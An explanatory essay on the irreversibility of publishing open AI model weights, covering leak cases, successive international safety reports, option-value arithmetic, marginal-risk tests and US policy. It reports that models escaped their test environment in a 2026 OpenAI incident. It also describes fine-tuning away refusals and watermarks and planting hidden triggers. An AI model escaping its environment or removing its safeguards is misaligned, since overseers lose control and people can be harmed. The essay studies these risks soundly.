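# The irreversibility of releasing open model weights as a risk factor

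## Why published weights cannot be recalled

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists largely of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what the model outputs for a given input. If a developer publishes the weights, the model becomes open-weight, and anyone can download, run and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users can reach the model only through an app or an online interface, if at all.

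A developer can shut down an interface but cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded, because each download is a complete working copy. This irreversibility comes up throughout the debate about open release. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) discusses it under risk factors, which are conditions that make harms more likely or worse without being harms themselves. Governments launched the study behind the report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

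### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of weights until the outputs match the training data. The computing for Google's Gemini cost an estimated $191 million, according to Bengio (2025), the *International AI Safety Report*, which is the first full edition of the same study (the 2025 Report). Changing the finished weights by fine-tuning, which is further training on extra data, takes far less money, computing power and skill than training from scratch. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model a minority language or the conventions of medical notes.

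The same procedure can remove safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Some are in the weights themselves, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs that a host runs to screen users' inputs and the model's outputs. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the host's filters and fine-tune it to stop refusing. They can then share the altered model with everyone else, as the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes in the *Background* chapter of its July 2024 report on open weights.

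### From fully closed to fully open

Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them that. An open source licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose, and experts still disagree about whether the training code and data must come with it. Meta's Llama models meet neither condition, because their licence restricts use and Meta publishes the code for running them but not the code for training them. The distinction matters little for recall, since a restrictive licence does not make a file any harder to copy.

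The 2025 Report and its February 2026 successor (the 2026 Report; Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) both place models on a seven-step scale. The first three columns below follow these reports, and the last is inferred from where the weights are held.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example | What the developer can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | Everything |
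| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 | Access, for everyone |
| Access through an API (a programming interface) | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Access, for everyone |
| API access to fine-tuning | Also adapt the model through the developer's interface | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Access, including to adapted versions |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run them anywhere | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | Its own download page |
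| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also inspect and rerun the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) | Its own download page |
| Fully open | The same, without restrictions on use | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) | Its own download page |

Release becomes irreversible at the fifth row of the table. At any of the first four levels, a developer can widen access and narrow it again. Once it moves to the fifth, it can still add openness by publishing data or code, but it cannot return to a more restricted level.

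### Why copies stay out of reach

Model files are large by everyday standards and small by the standards of what a disk holds. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. Stored in the common 16-bit format, each takes two bytes:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 billion bytes, or about 810 GB.

A model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 GB at 16-bit precision, which fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Downloading it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 1.8 hours. Users can shrink the file by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. The model needs 405 GB at one byte per weight and about 203 GB at half a byte. Even a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at 16-bit precision, which still fits on one drive.

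Copies can also spread without a central server that the developer could shut down. The French company Mistral AI, for example, published its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another. Users also quantize weights, prune them (delete some), fine-tune them, or merge several models into one, and each change produces a new file that a search for exact duplicates would miss.

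Running a model is harder than storing it. To answer a request, Llama 3.1 405B needs most of its hundreds of gigabytes of weights in fast memory, which an ordinary laptop does not have. NTIA concludes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands are more effective than they are against small models run at home. This limits who can use a large model that has been leaked or withdrawn, but it does not remove existing copies. The limit is also weaker for users who can rent computing power without telling the provider what it is for.

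A release becomes irreversible only once somebody has copied the weights. A developer who deletes a model that nobody has downloaded has withdrawn it completely, and plenty of uploads attract no attention. GitHub, the code-hosting site, told NTIA that material posted online is obscure by default and that wide availability depends on platforms that help people find it. A capable model from a well-known company is likely to stay obscure only very briefly.

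### What a developer can still do

The most direct measure is a takedown, in which a developer deletes its own page and asks hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, to remove other people's copies. According to the 2025 Report, this stops many casual users who want an easy way to cause harm, but not anyone well motivated. Developers can use copyright law to request removal, but under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, which covers the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an uploader who disputes a takedown gets the material back after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court. Files removed from one site may also reappear on another. When the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting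 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Some licences, such as the Responsible AI License, forbid harmful uses. A company with assets and a reputation has reason to obey these terms, but someone planning fraud can ignore them because a licence does not physically prevent misuse.

The developer can also publish a corrected version. This is the right remedy for an unintended flaw, such as a bias or a security hole, but it works only if the people who built products on the old weights switch to the new ones. Nothing obliges them to, and their products keep the flaw until they do. A user who values the old version because it is dangerous will keep it.

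The host of a closed model, by contrast, can change the model on its own servers, so that every user gets the new version at the next request, and can switch it off if the fault is bad enough. It can also watch for misuse, which a developer cannot do once the model runs on other people's machines. The host keeps this control only while the weights stay secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Llama 3.1 405B reportedly leaked before Meta's official release.

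### Three attempts at withdrawal

The best-known case is the leak of Meta's LLaMA, the first of the Llama models. Meta announced it in February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers, under a non-commercial licence. Within about a week, a user of the message board 4chan had posted a BitTorrent link to them. Meta did not deny the leak, as Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported, and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers while it sent out takedown requests. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository containing a script that fetched the weights from elsewhere. GitHub acted against that repository and its copies, a total of 403 repositories.

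None of this affected the torrent. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the full model was available to anyone, anywhere in the world. They accepted that openness helps research and competition, but complained that Meta should have foreseen the spread and that LLaMA, unlike a centrally hosted model, would now always be available to criminals. The case counts against the idea that a developer can share weights with a large group of approved users and keep them within that group, since a single unauthorised upload was enough to spread them beyond it.

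In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded it and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft controlled the original page, but deleting the model there did not remove the copies.

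The third model, the 2022 image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, had been public for about two years before it was removed. It was among the tools built on a dataset in which the Stanford researcher David Thiel found links to suspected child sexual abuse imagery. Thiel's group identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images. In August 2024, ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that the company Runway had removed that version from Hugging Face, days after a researcher asked why it was still there. Runway described this as the planned retirement of models it no longer maintained, not as a recall.

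After Runway removed Stable Diffusion v1.5 from Hugging Face, other users soon posted copies on the same site. ZXC172 posted what the page describes as an archival re-upload, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, and flishh offered a mirror in *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. In the forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 took the missing page for a licence problem and asked for access. Someone replied that the repository had been deleted and pointed to another with the same content. Finding a copy took no special skill, because the re-uploads were on the site where the original had been.

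The copies survived in these cases. Takedowns may still deter casual users, but this effect is unmeasured because the cases include no count of the people who gave up when the original page disappeared.

### The point in three editions of the international report

Section 4.4.1 of Bengio's Interim Report lists seven technical risk factors:

- General-purpose AI has so many uses that nobody can test them all.
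- Developers understand little of how their models work inside.
- Models can act on goals that nobody intended.
- A faulty system can reach very large numbers of users quickly.
- Methods for assessing risk are immature.
- Developers cannot prevent even overtly harmful behaviour in all circumstances.
- Some developers are building systems that act with less and less human oversight.

The report does not list open release as a separate item but discusses it under the fourth, rapid global spread. It notes that after an open release there is "no practical way to erase the model from the market" if the model turns out to have faults or to enable malicious use. It also notes that openness can help with faults, because more people can find them, developers can repair them and urge users to update, and customised versions may not share them. Neither repair nor customisation prevents deliberate misuse,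 however, and how much that matters depends on marginal risk, meaning what the release adds to the dangers that existing models and other technologies already pose. Closed models can also spread a fault quickly. ChatGPT, for example, passed 100 million users within two months of its launch. The report expressly declines to assess the overall impact of open models.

The May 2024 claim concerned only one way in which a fault or a dangerous capability can have lasting effects. It did not settle whether publishing weights does more harm than good.

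The 2025 Report covered the subject in its own section, 2.4, in the chapter on risks. That section replaced the sentence about erasing a model from the market with a statement that nobody can carry out a "wholesale rollback" of existing copies, and noted that Llama 3.1 405B fits on a USB stick. Section 3.2.1 kept the older passage but made an important change by calling the lack of any practical way to roll back access "a risk factor for open-weight models". The Interim Report had applied that label to rapid spread in general. The 2025 Report still included the ChatGPT comparison and mentioned the benefits of outside scrutiny.

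The 2026 Report moved the discussion again, to section 3.4 in the chapter on risk management, and stated the point more firmly under the headline "Open-weight model releases are irreversible." The text below the headline is close to the 2025 version and still concedes that takedowns obstruct casual users. The firmer wording did not come from any new discovery about copying, which had worked the same way since the LLaMA leak. But the 2026 Report used the point differently, as a reason for developers to test open-weight models before release, with extra tests for what the models can do after someone has fine-tuned the safeguards away.

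## The case for restraint before an irreversible step

The 2026 Report's response to irreversibility was fairly modest. It said developers should test open-weight models more thoroughly before release. Other researchers argue that developers should withhold the weights of some models, at least for a time. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues (2023) set out this view at length in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that openness had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, but worried that some future highly capable models might do enough damage to outweigh the benefits of opening them.

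*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, including Seger (2026), turns this worry into practical questions by listing 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models, also accepts the premise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote for Z.AI and the social enterprise Concordia AI, treats the irreversibility of release as a defining feature of the problem.

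### How a missed flaw becomes permanent

A tester who gets a model to help plan a cyberattack knows that it can help, but if the model doesn't help, it may be harmless or the tester may have asked in the wrong way. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that, after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still restrict Opus 4.6 later because it was a closed model.

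Open weights make safety testing harder because testers have to anticipate how other people will modify the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for another purpose. Standard evaluations often miss this change.

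After release, many more people use a model, and they find problems the testers missed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published that August. People download it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a better model, but it could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

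Özcan and colleagues conclude that the world may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has released and misused it. They add that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, which goes too far. Years of open releases without a catastrophe are some evidence that the models released in those years are safe, but much weaker evidence about models with new capabilities, which are the ones that concern advocates of restraint.

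### The oversight that goes with the weights

A company that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, and most of its other controls depend on this. It can check who its customers are, notice an account that keeps asking for malware, ban that account, and work out after an attack which customer was responsible. Tse and colleagues note that once the weights are public, the developer can neither observe misuse nor trace it to a source. It also can't ban misusers, because they don't need an account with the developer to run the model.

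Tse and colleagues concede that a host has only a limited view of what customers eventually do with a model's outputs. Open release therefore gives up only partial control, and the size of the loss depends on how much misuse hosts catch.

Losing the ability to update every user at once matters most when many products are built on the same base model. A security flaw in that model can cause many of them to fail at the same time, and each product's maker has to fix it separately.

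Labelling also becomes unenforceable once the weights are released. A host can watermark a model's output as it is produced, adding a hidden pattern that identifies the text or images as AI-generated. Someone running the model at home can leave out the code that adds the watermark. If the developer has trained the watermark into the weights, the user can remove it by fine-tuning. Without it, platforms and fact-checkers find it harder to recognise fakes, and investigators find it harder to trace who made them.

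Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Suppose one company trains a model, a hobbyist in another country fine-tunes it, a third person merges the result with a different model, and a small firm builds an app on the merged model. If the app harms somebody, any of the four may have introduced the fault. Casper and colleagues warn that a long supply chain makes accountability difficult to establish and gives a single participant more chances to plant harmful behaviour, such as a hidden trigger.

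This part of the argument has limits. Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models, because running and fine-tuning them takes so much computing power and expertise. They also leave the risk of humans losing control of AI out of their framework, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. For misuse and accidents, they recommend a wider margin of safety, in which an open-weight model triggers concern at a lower level of capability than a closed one, since the developer has fewer ways to make up for a mistake later.

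### What the option to withdraw is worth

Economists have studied decisions of this kind since *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which examined the development of natural areas. A government that preserves a valley can still build there later, but once it builds, it cannot get the valley back. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, it should count the lost choice as a cost of building now, even if it is not particularly risk-averse.

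An invented example shows how the same reasoning applies to a model. Suppose that a model yields 10 units of benefit a year for five years, after which it is obsolete. There is a 5% chance that it has a flaw costing 100 units a year for as long as people use it. The developer has three choices:

| Choice | Value if sound (95%) | Value if flawed (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in a form it can withdraw, and withdraw after six months if flawed | 50 | 5 − 50 = −45 | 45.25 |
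| Publish the weights now | 50 | 50 − 500 = −450 | 25 |
| Wait a year for a test that reveals any flaw, then publish only if sound | 40 | 0 | 38 |

The model and the flaw are the same in the first two rows, so the 20.25-unit gap between them is the value of being able to withdraw the model. The third row shows how much of that value a developer can recover by waiting. A year's delay with no test would be worth only 20 units, because the developer would lose a year of benefit and still face the same 5% risk over the remaining four years. The test raises this to 38. Arrow and Fisher call the 18-unit difference quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open while information arrives.

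Waiting is not always better. If the probability of a flaw is *p*, the two ways of publishing the weights compare as follows:

Publish now: 50 − 500*p*

Wait a year: 40 × (1 − *p*) = 40 − 40*p*

The two are equal when 460*p* = 10, or when *p* is about 2.2%. If *p* is lower, the developer should publish immediately, even though the release can't be undone.

The result also depends on the quality of the test. If the test catches only half of all flaws, waiting is worth 29 instead of 38, and if it catches fewer than about 28%, waiting is worse than publishing immediately. This is awkward for advocates of restraint, because their argument starts from the weakness of tests before release, but delay helps only if the developer learns something from it. With a real model, the developer also has to estimate the 5% and the 100. People who disagree about release often disagree about those two numbers,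 and this calculation cannot resolve that disagreement.

### Withholding also has costs that nobody can recover

A year of lost benefit is also irreversible, because a later release cannot recover it. In the example, the loss is 10 units. Many organisations think the real loss is large. According to Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 others signed a letter in the summer of 2026 that favoured open weights and urged policymakers to use targeted measures rather than sweeping restrictions.

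Delaying a release may also do harm beyond the lost time. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority or cede the global ecosystem to China. If people build their products on whatever models are available this year, they may not want to switch to a safer one that arrives next year.

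The usual reply is that a developer that waits can still publish later, so it loses only the benefit from the period of delay, whereas a published flaw keeps doing damage for as long as people use the copies. This is a good defence of a short wait with a definite purpose, but it does not support withholding a model forever. In the example, never releasing the model is worth nothing, which is worse than the 25 units from publishing it immediately with the flaw undetected. Hedlin's worry also weakens the case for waiting. If a year's delay permanently drove away a little over a third of the users, and benefit fell in proportion, the 38 units would drop below 25.

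In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece for the newsletter Transformer, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest that one major misuse could turn the public against open models and end openness altogether. They offer no precedent for this political prediction. But the loss of openness might also be irreversible, so a developer who shares their view has a reason for caution even if it cares only about keeping models open.

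### Closed models can escape too

Keeping the weights private does not guarantee control over them. Capable thieves may get past a company's security and copy them. Competitors can also send a closed model many requests and train their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. This can reproduce some of what the model does without the original weights, and if the competitors publish their model's weights, nobody can recall those either.

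In more recent incidents, models have escaped their developers' control through their own actions. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped. A model can escape in this sense, by acting outside its test environment, while its weights stay on the company's servers, where the company can still shut it down.

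Lieu and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, want to preserve that ability. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to remain able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. Taken literally, this requirement would be impossible to meet for a model whose weights the developer had published.

Theft and distillation narrow the difference between closed and open models without removing it. A thief may well keep the weights secret, since they are worth more if they aren't shared, while a public release gives them to everybody on the same day. A competitor needs a great many answers to distil a model well, and a host can look for accounts that collect them. As a rough illustration, suppose that the hosted model in the example has a 20% chance of leaking and (pessimistically) that a leak is as bad as publishing the weights on the first day. The expected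 value of hosting falls from 45.25 to 41.2, still well above the 25 for immediate publication. Waiting a year would become the better choice only if the chance of a leak exceeded about 36%.

The objection does show that a policy of restraint achieves little without good security. Some legislators have drawn the same conclusion. Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident", as does loss of control (see the section-by-section summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). This part of the definition would not cover a developer that publishes its own weights, because the developer has authorised the access.

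### What advocates of restraint ask for

The mildest proposal is staged release, in which a developer offers partial access first and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Casper and colleagues recommend more research on staged release because it lets the developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still can. In the example, six months of hosted access followed by publication is worth the full 45.25 units if a flaw would show up in that time and users get as much from the hosted version. Even if they got only half as much during those six months, the plan would be worth 42.75 units, well above the value of waiting a year for a test. A serious limitation is that hosted access reveals little about what people will do with the model once they can fine-tune it freely.

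Auditors with full access to the weights could examine this before release. OpenAI ran a similar check itself on gpt-oss. It postponed the release in July 2025, trained the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Özcan and colleagues find the approach sensible but object that OpenAI judged the results by its own framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

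In a September 2026 letter, a coalition including Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the US Senate to make independent audits mandatory. The letter covers advanced AI in general. An audit of an open-weight model would be much less informative if the auditors could only send it requests, because people who download the model can do more than that.

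Auditors also need to know whom they are guarding against. A model that gives no useful help to a lone amateur may help a funded group with a laboratory and two years to work. Zhang proposes that testers specify the attacker in advance by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would make clear which attackers a reassuring result applies to, though it would not prove the model safe.

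Tiered release sets stricter conditions for publishing weights as models become more capable. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, and note that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They suggest that for the most dangerous capabilities, developers might give the weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Verification did not prevent the LLaMA leak, however, in which one recipient shared the file.

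"Demonstrated safety" is also a difficult standard if Krueger is right about what tests can show. Read strictly, it would block every capable model. A more workable rule would allow release when a model falls clearly short of a dangerous capability even after hostile fine-tuning. This is close to the wider margin that Tse and colleagues recommend, though somebody would still have to decide how wide the margin should be.

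Licensing would give that decision to a government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills under discussion in the US Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. One is the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. An outline published two weeks earlier combines mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and outside checks with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval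 before releasing an advanced model.

That difference in timing is crucial for open weights because only a decision made before release can prevent copies from existing. An emergency order can shut down a hosted model completely, but it can achieve little more than a takedown of public weights. Slater, arguing for openness, makes a related complaint that lawmakers too often assume a single company controls what happens to its product. In California, open-source developers persuaded legislators to correct such assumptions without abandoning the safety goals.

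Requiring a licence to publish weights would also raise a constitutional question in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. Export controls could also serve as a form of licensing, but Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks they can work only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. Another difficulty for an American licensing system is that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, as Hedlin points out.

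## The case for openness, judged by marginal risk

Defenders of open weights rarely deny that a release is permanent. In a July 2026 letter supporting open weights, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). The case for openness rests instead on the claims that the benefits are large and that most releases add little to existing dangers.

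### What people gain from open weights

Few organisations can afford to train a large model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early-2024 rental prices. Anyone who downloads the weights pays only to run them. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* describes a founder whose personal AI bill fell from $800 a month to zero (presumably leaving out hardware and electricity). It also mentions Lindy, an AI assistant whose makers replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash.

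Safety researchers outside the big companies need weights for experiments that examine a model's inner workings. They also need the model to stay the same so that others can repeat the experiment, and developers of closed models regularly retire theirs. Safeguards can also interfere with research. One group that simulated online behaviour, including toxic speech, chose models without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the output. But weights alone often aren't enough. To trace a bias to its origin, researchers also need the training data, which most developers of open-weight models don't release.

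Open weights also let people adapt a model to purposes its developer never considered. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) gives the example of an online therapy chatbot. Its makers can filter out harmful mental-health content that the developer of a general-purpose model might overlook, so customisation can strengthen safeguards as well as remove them. Researchers in Taiwan have adapted a model to local language and culture. Hospitals and banks can run a model on their own machines without sending patient or customer records to anyone else. Business customers also avoid depending on one supplier, a benefit stressed in the July letter published by Microsoft (2026).

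Open weights also have a benefit that is political as much as economic, because they let people other than the developer set a model's limits. The developer of a closed model decides alone what it will and will not do, even when millions of people rely on it for information. Kapoor and colleagues add that varied models make society less vulnerable to a single fault. They compare the danger to Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected a large share of the world's computer processors. Open weights reduce this danger only if people actually use varied models.

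The effect on market power is less clear. Free weights help companies that build applications, but do little to reduce the power of the few firms that supply chips and computing. The 2025 Report describes the effect on competition among model developers as uncertain. A free model from a very large company may hurt smaller developers who have to charge for theirs. Kapoor and colleagues admit that the economic benefits are largely undocumented, and ask competition regulators to measure them.

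Commercial interest explains some of the enthusiasm for open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that chip sellers gain from having as many models as possible in use, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by selling access to closed ones. Yet OpenAI signed the July letter, and Anthropic opposes blanket bans on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

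### A six-step test

Measuring marginal risk requires a comparison with existing models and other technologies. Kapoor and colleagues adapted a method from computer security, where analysts describe the attacker and the existing defences before they estimate a danger. The table gives their six steps and summarises their 2024 answers for one threat, fake sexual images of real people.

| Step | Question | Answer for fake sexual images |
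|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know and of public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Already serious: people have long used Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on Telegram had produced over 100,000 such images of women |
| 3. Existing defences | What limits the harm today? | Social media platforms can remove images, and a non-profit coordinates takedowns across them |
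| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | Users can fine-tune a model to depict one particular person and share it with non-experts, and there are real victims |
| 5. Ease of defence | Can new defences keep up? | Controlling the base models is not feasible, since many run on a phone or laptop, but platforms can act against specially tailored versions |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Better safeguards in future models would not stop people from misusing the ones already released |

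Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk here and that defence looks hard. The test can therefore count against openness, even in the hands of sympathetic researchers. (Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.)

Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite result for software that automatically searches for security flaws, rating its marginal risk as low. Attackers had used such tools for years before language models existed, and defenders can use them to find and repair the flaws first. A closed model's host would also struggle to tell an attacker from a security tester, because both ask the same questions. The low rating assumes that defenders will keep their better access to the best tools.

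They then scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. Seger and colleagues, for example, described the threat of cyberattacks but did not describe the existing risk or give evidence of marginal risk. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) calls an MIT study a cautionary tale because it did not compare open models with closed ones or with a web search.

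An incomplete study cannot show on its own that open models increase the risk, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't necessarily wrong. The standard is also rather hard for Seger and colleagues to meet, because they were mainly worried about future models, and nobody can measure the misuse of a model that doesn't exist yet.

### How NTIA applied the test

The US government adopted the same approach. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the benefits and risks of powerful models with widely available weights (Executive Order 14110). NTIA, the agency responsible, received 332 comments, held two public events and published its findings on 30 July 2024.

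The order limited the study to models with at least tens of billions of weights, and NTIA left out anything below 10 billion. This excluded many capable open models and every open image generator of the time. NTIA therefore had to extrapolate from models outside its remit when it considered fake sexual images.

NTIA defined marginal risk more strictly than Kapoor and colleagues did. A risk counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

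- It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from smaller models and from other technologies, such as search engines.
- Future releases would add it to what already published models make possible.

The last condition exists because releasing weights is irreversible. NTIA accepted that developers "cannot rescind access" to published weights, so a restriction works best on models that have not yet been released. But NTIA warned against concluding that an unsafe release is wise as long as equally unsafe systems already exist.

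In 2024 there was little evidence of marginal risk from open weights. NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. It thought phishing and other social engineering might be the largest near-term addition to cybersecurity risk, but called the overall effect on cybersecurity unclear. It worried that rival states could build military systems on American weights, though it also thought open American models would spread American technology and standards. The clearest harm was abusive sexual imagery, which Kapoor and colleagues had identified and which people were already making with open models.

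NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting weights but did not rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government continually collect evidence through research and, if necessary, compulsory audits. The government would evaluate that evidence against agreed danger thresholds and track how long open models take to match the capabilities of closed ones. If the risks grew, it would act, possibly by restricting access to models.

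NTIA acknowledged that the programme might find evidence of danger only after somebody had released a dangerous model, which is too late if the weights are open. Its partial solution was to treat the best closed models as an early warning, because it expected open models to match them within months or years. In the chapter *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA quotes estimates of the lag in 2024 ranging from six months to a year and a half. Meta and EleutherAI replied that nobody could predict the lag reliably. The warning is useful only if the government can evaluate the closed model and act before an open model matches it.

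### American policy since January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. NTIA's programme consisted of recommendations, which the new administration was not obliged to carry out. The fate of the monitoring is poorly documented. Some comparable work continues elsewhere in the Commerce Department, where the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested DeepSeek's models.

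The administration's general support for open models is much easier to establish. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 strongly favoured open-source and open-weight AI, according to the law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress in September 2026. But the support has limits. Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026) notes that the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

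The government has also begun to review some advanced models before release, but not open ones. The review is based on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House showed companies a plan in August that exempts open models. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), developers would voluntarily submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and American open-weight models might face a review later if their capabilities leapt forward. The exact terms are hard to check because the White House had not published the framework by mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump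 Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

Given the irreversibility of open release, the exemption looks backwards, because the government examines only the models that their developers could still withdraw. A defender could cite NTIA's early-warning theory, under which reviewing closed models reveals what is coming as long as open models trail them. But if an open model reached a dangerous capability first, a later review would come too late.

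### Small additions add up

The 2025 Report accepts marginal risk as the agreed measure but warns that small increments accumulate, so some absolute limit is needed as well. Suppose that each release adds 5% to the risk that existed just before it. After fourteen releases, the total is:

1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98 times the original risk

The risk has nearly doubled, although no single release added more than 5%. This happened because each published model becomes part of the baseline risk against which assessors judge the next one. The same can happen with closed models, but their hosts can switch them off and lower the baseline again.

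Better defences can offset the growth. If society reduces the remaining risk by 3% between releases, by repairing software or filtering fake images, then each cycle multiplies the risk by 1.05 × 0.97, or about 1.019. After fourteen releases, the total is about 29% higher instead of 98%. Reductions of about 4.8% would keep the total constant. Many releases also add no risk, because a model that only matches its predecessors gives an attacker no new ability. The number of open models is therefore a poor guide to total risk, which depends on how often a release allows something new and whether defences improve fast enough between releases.

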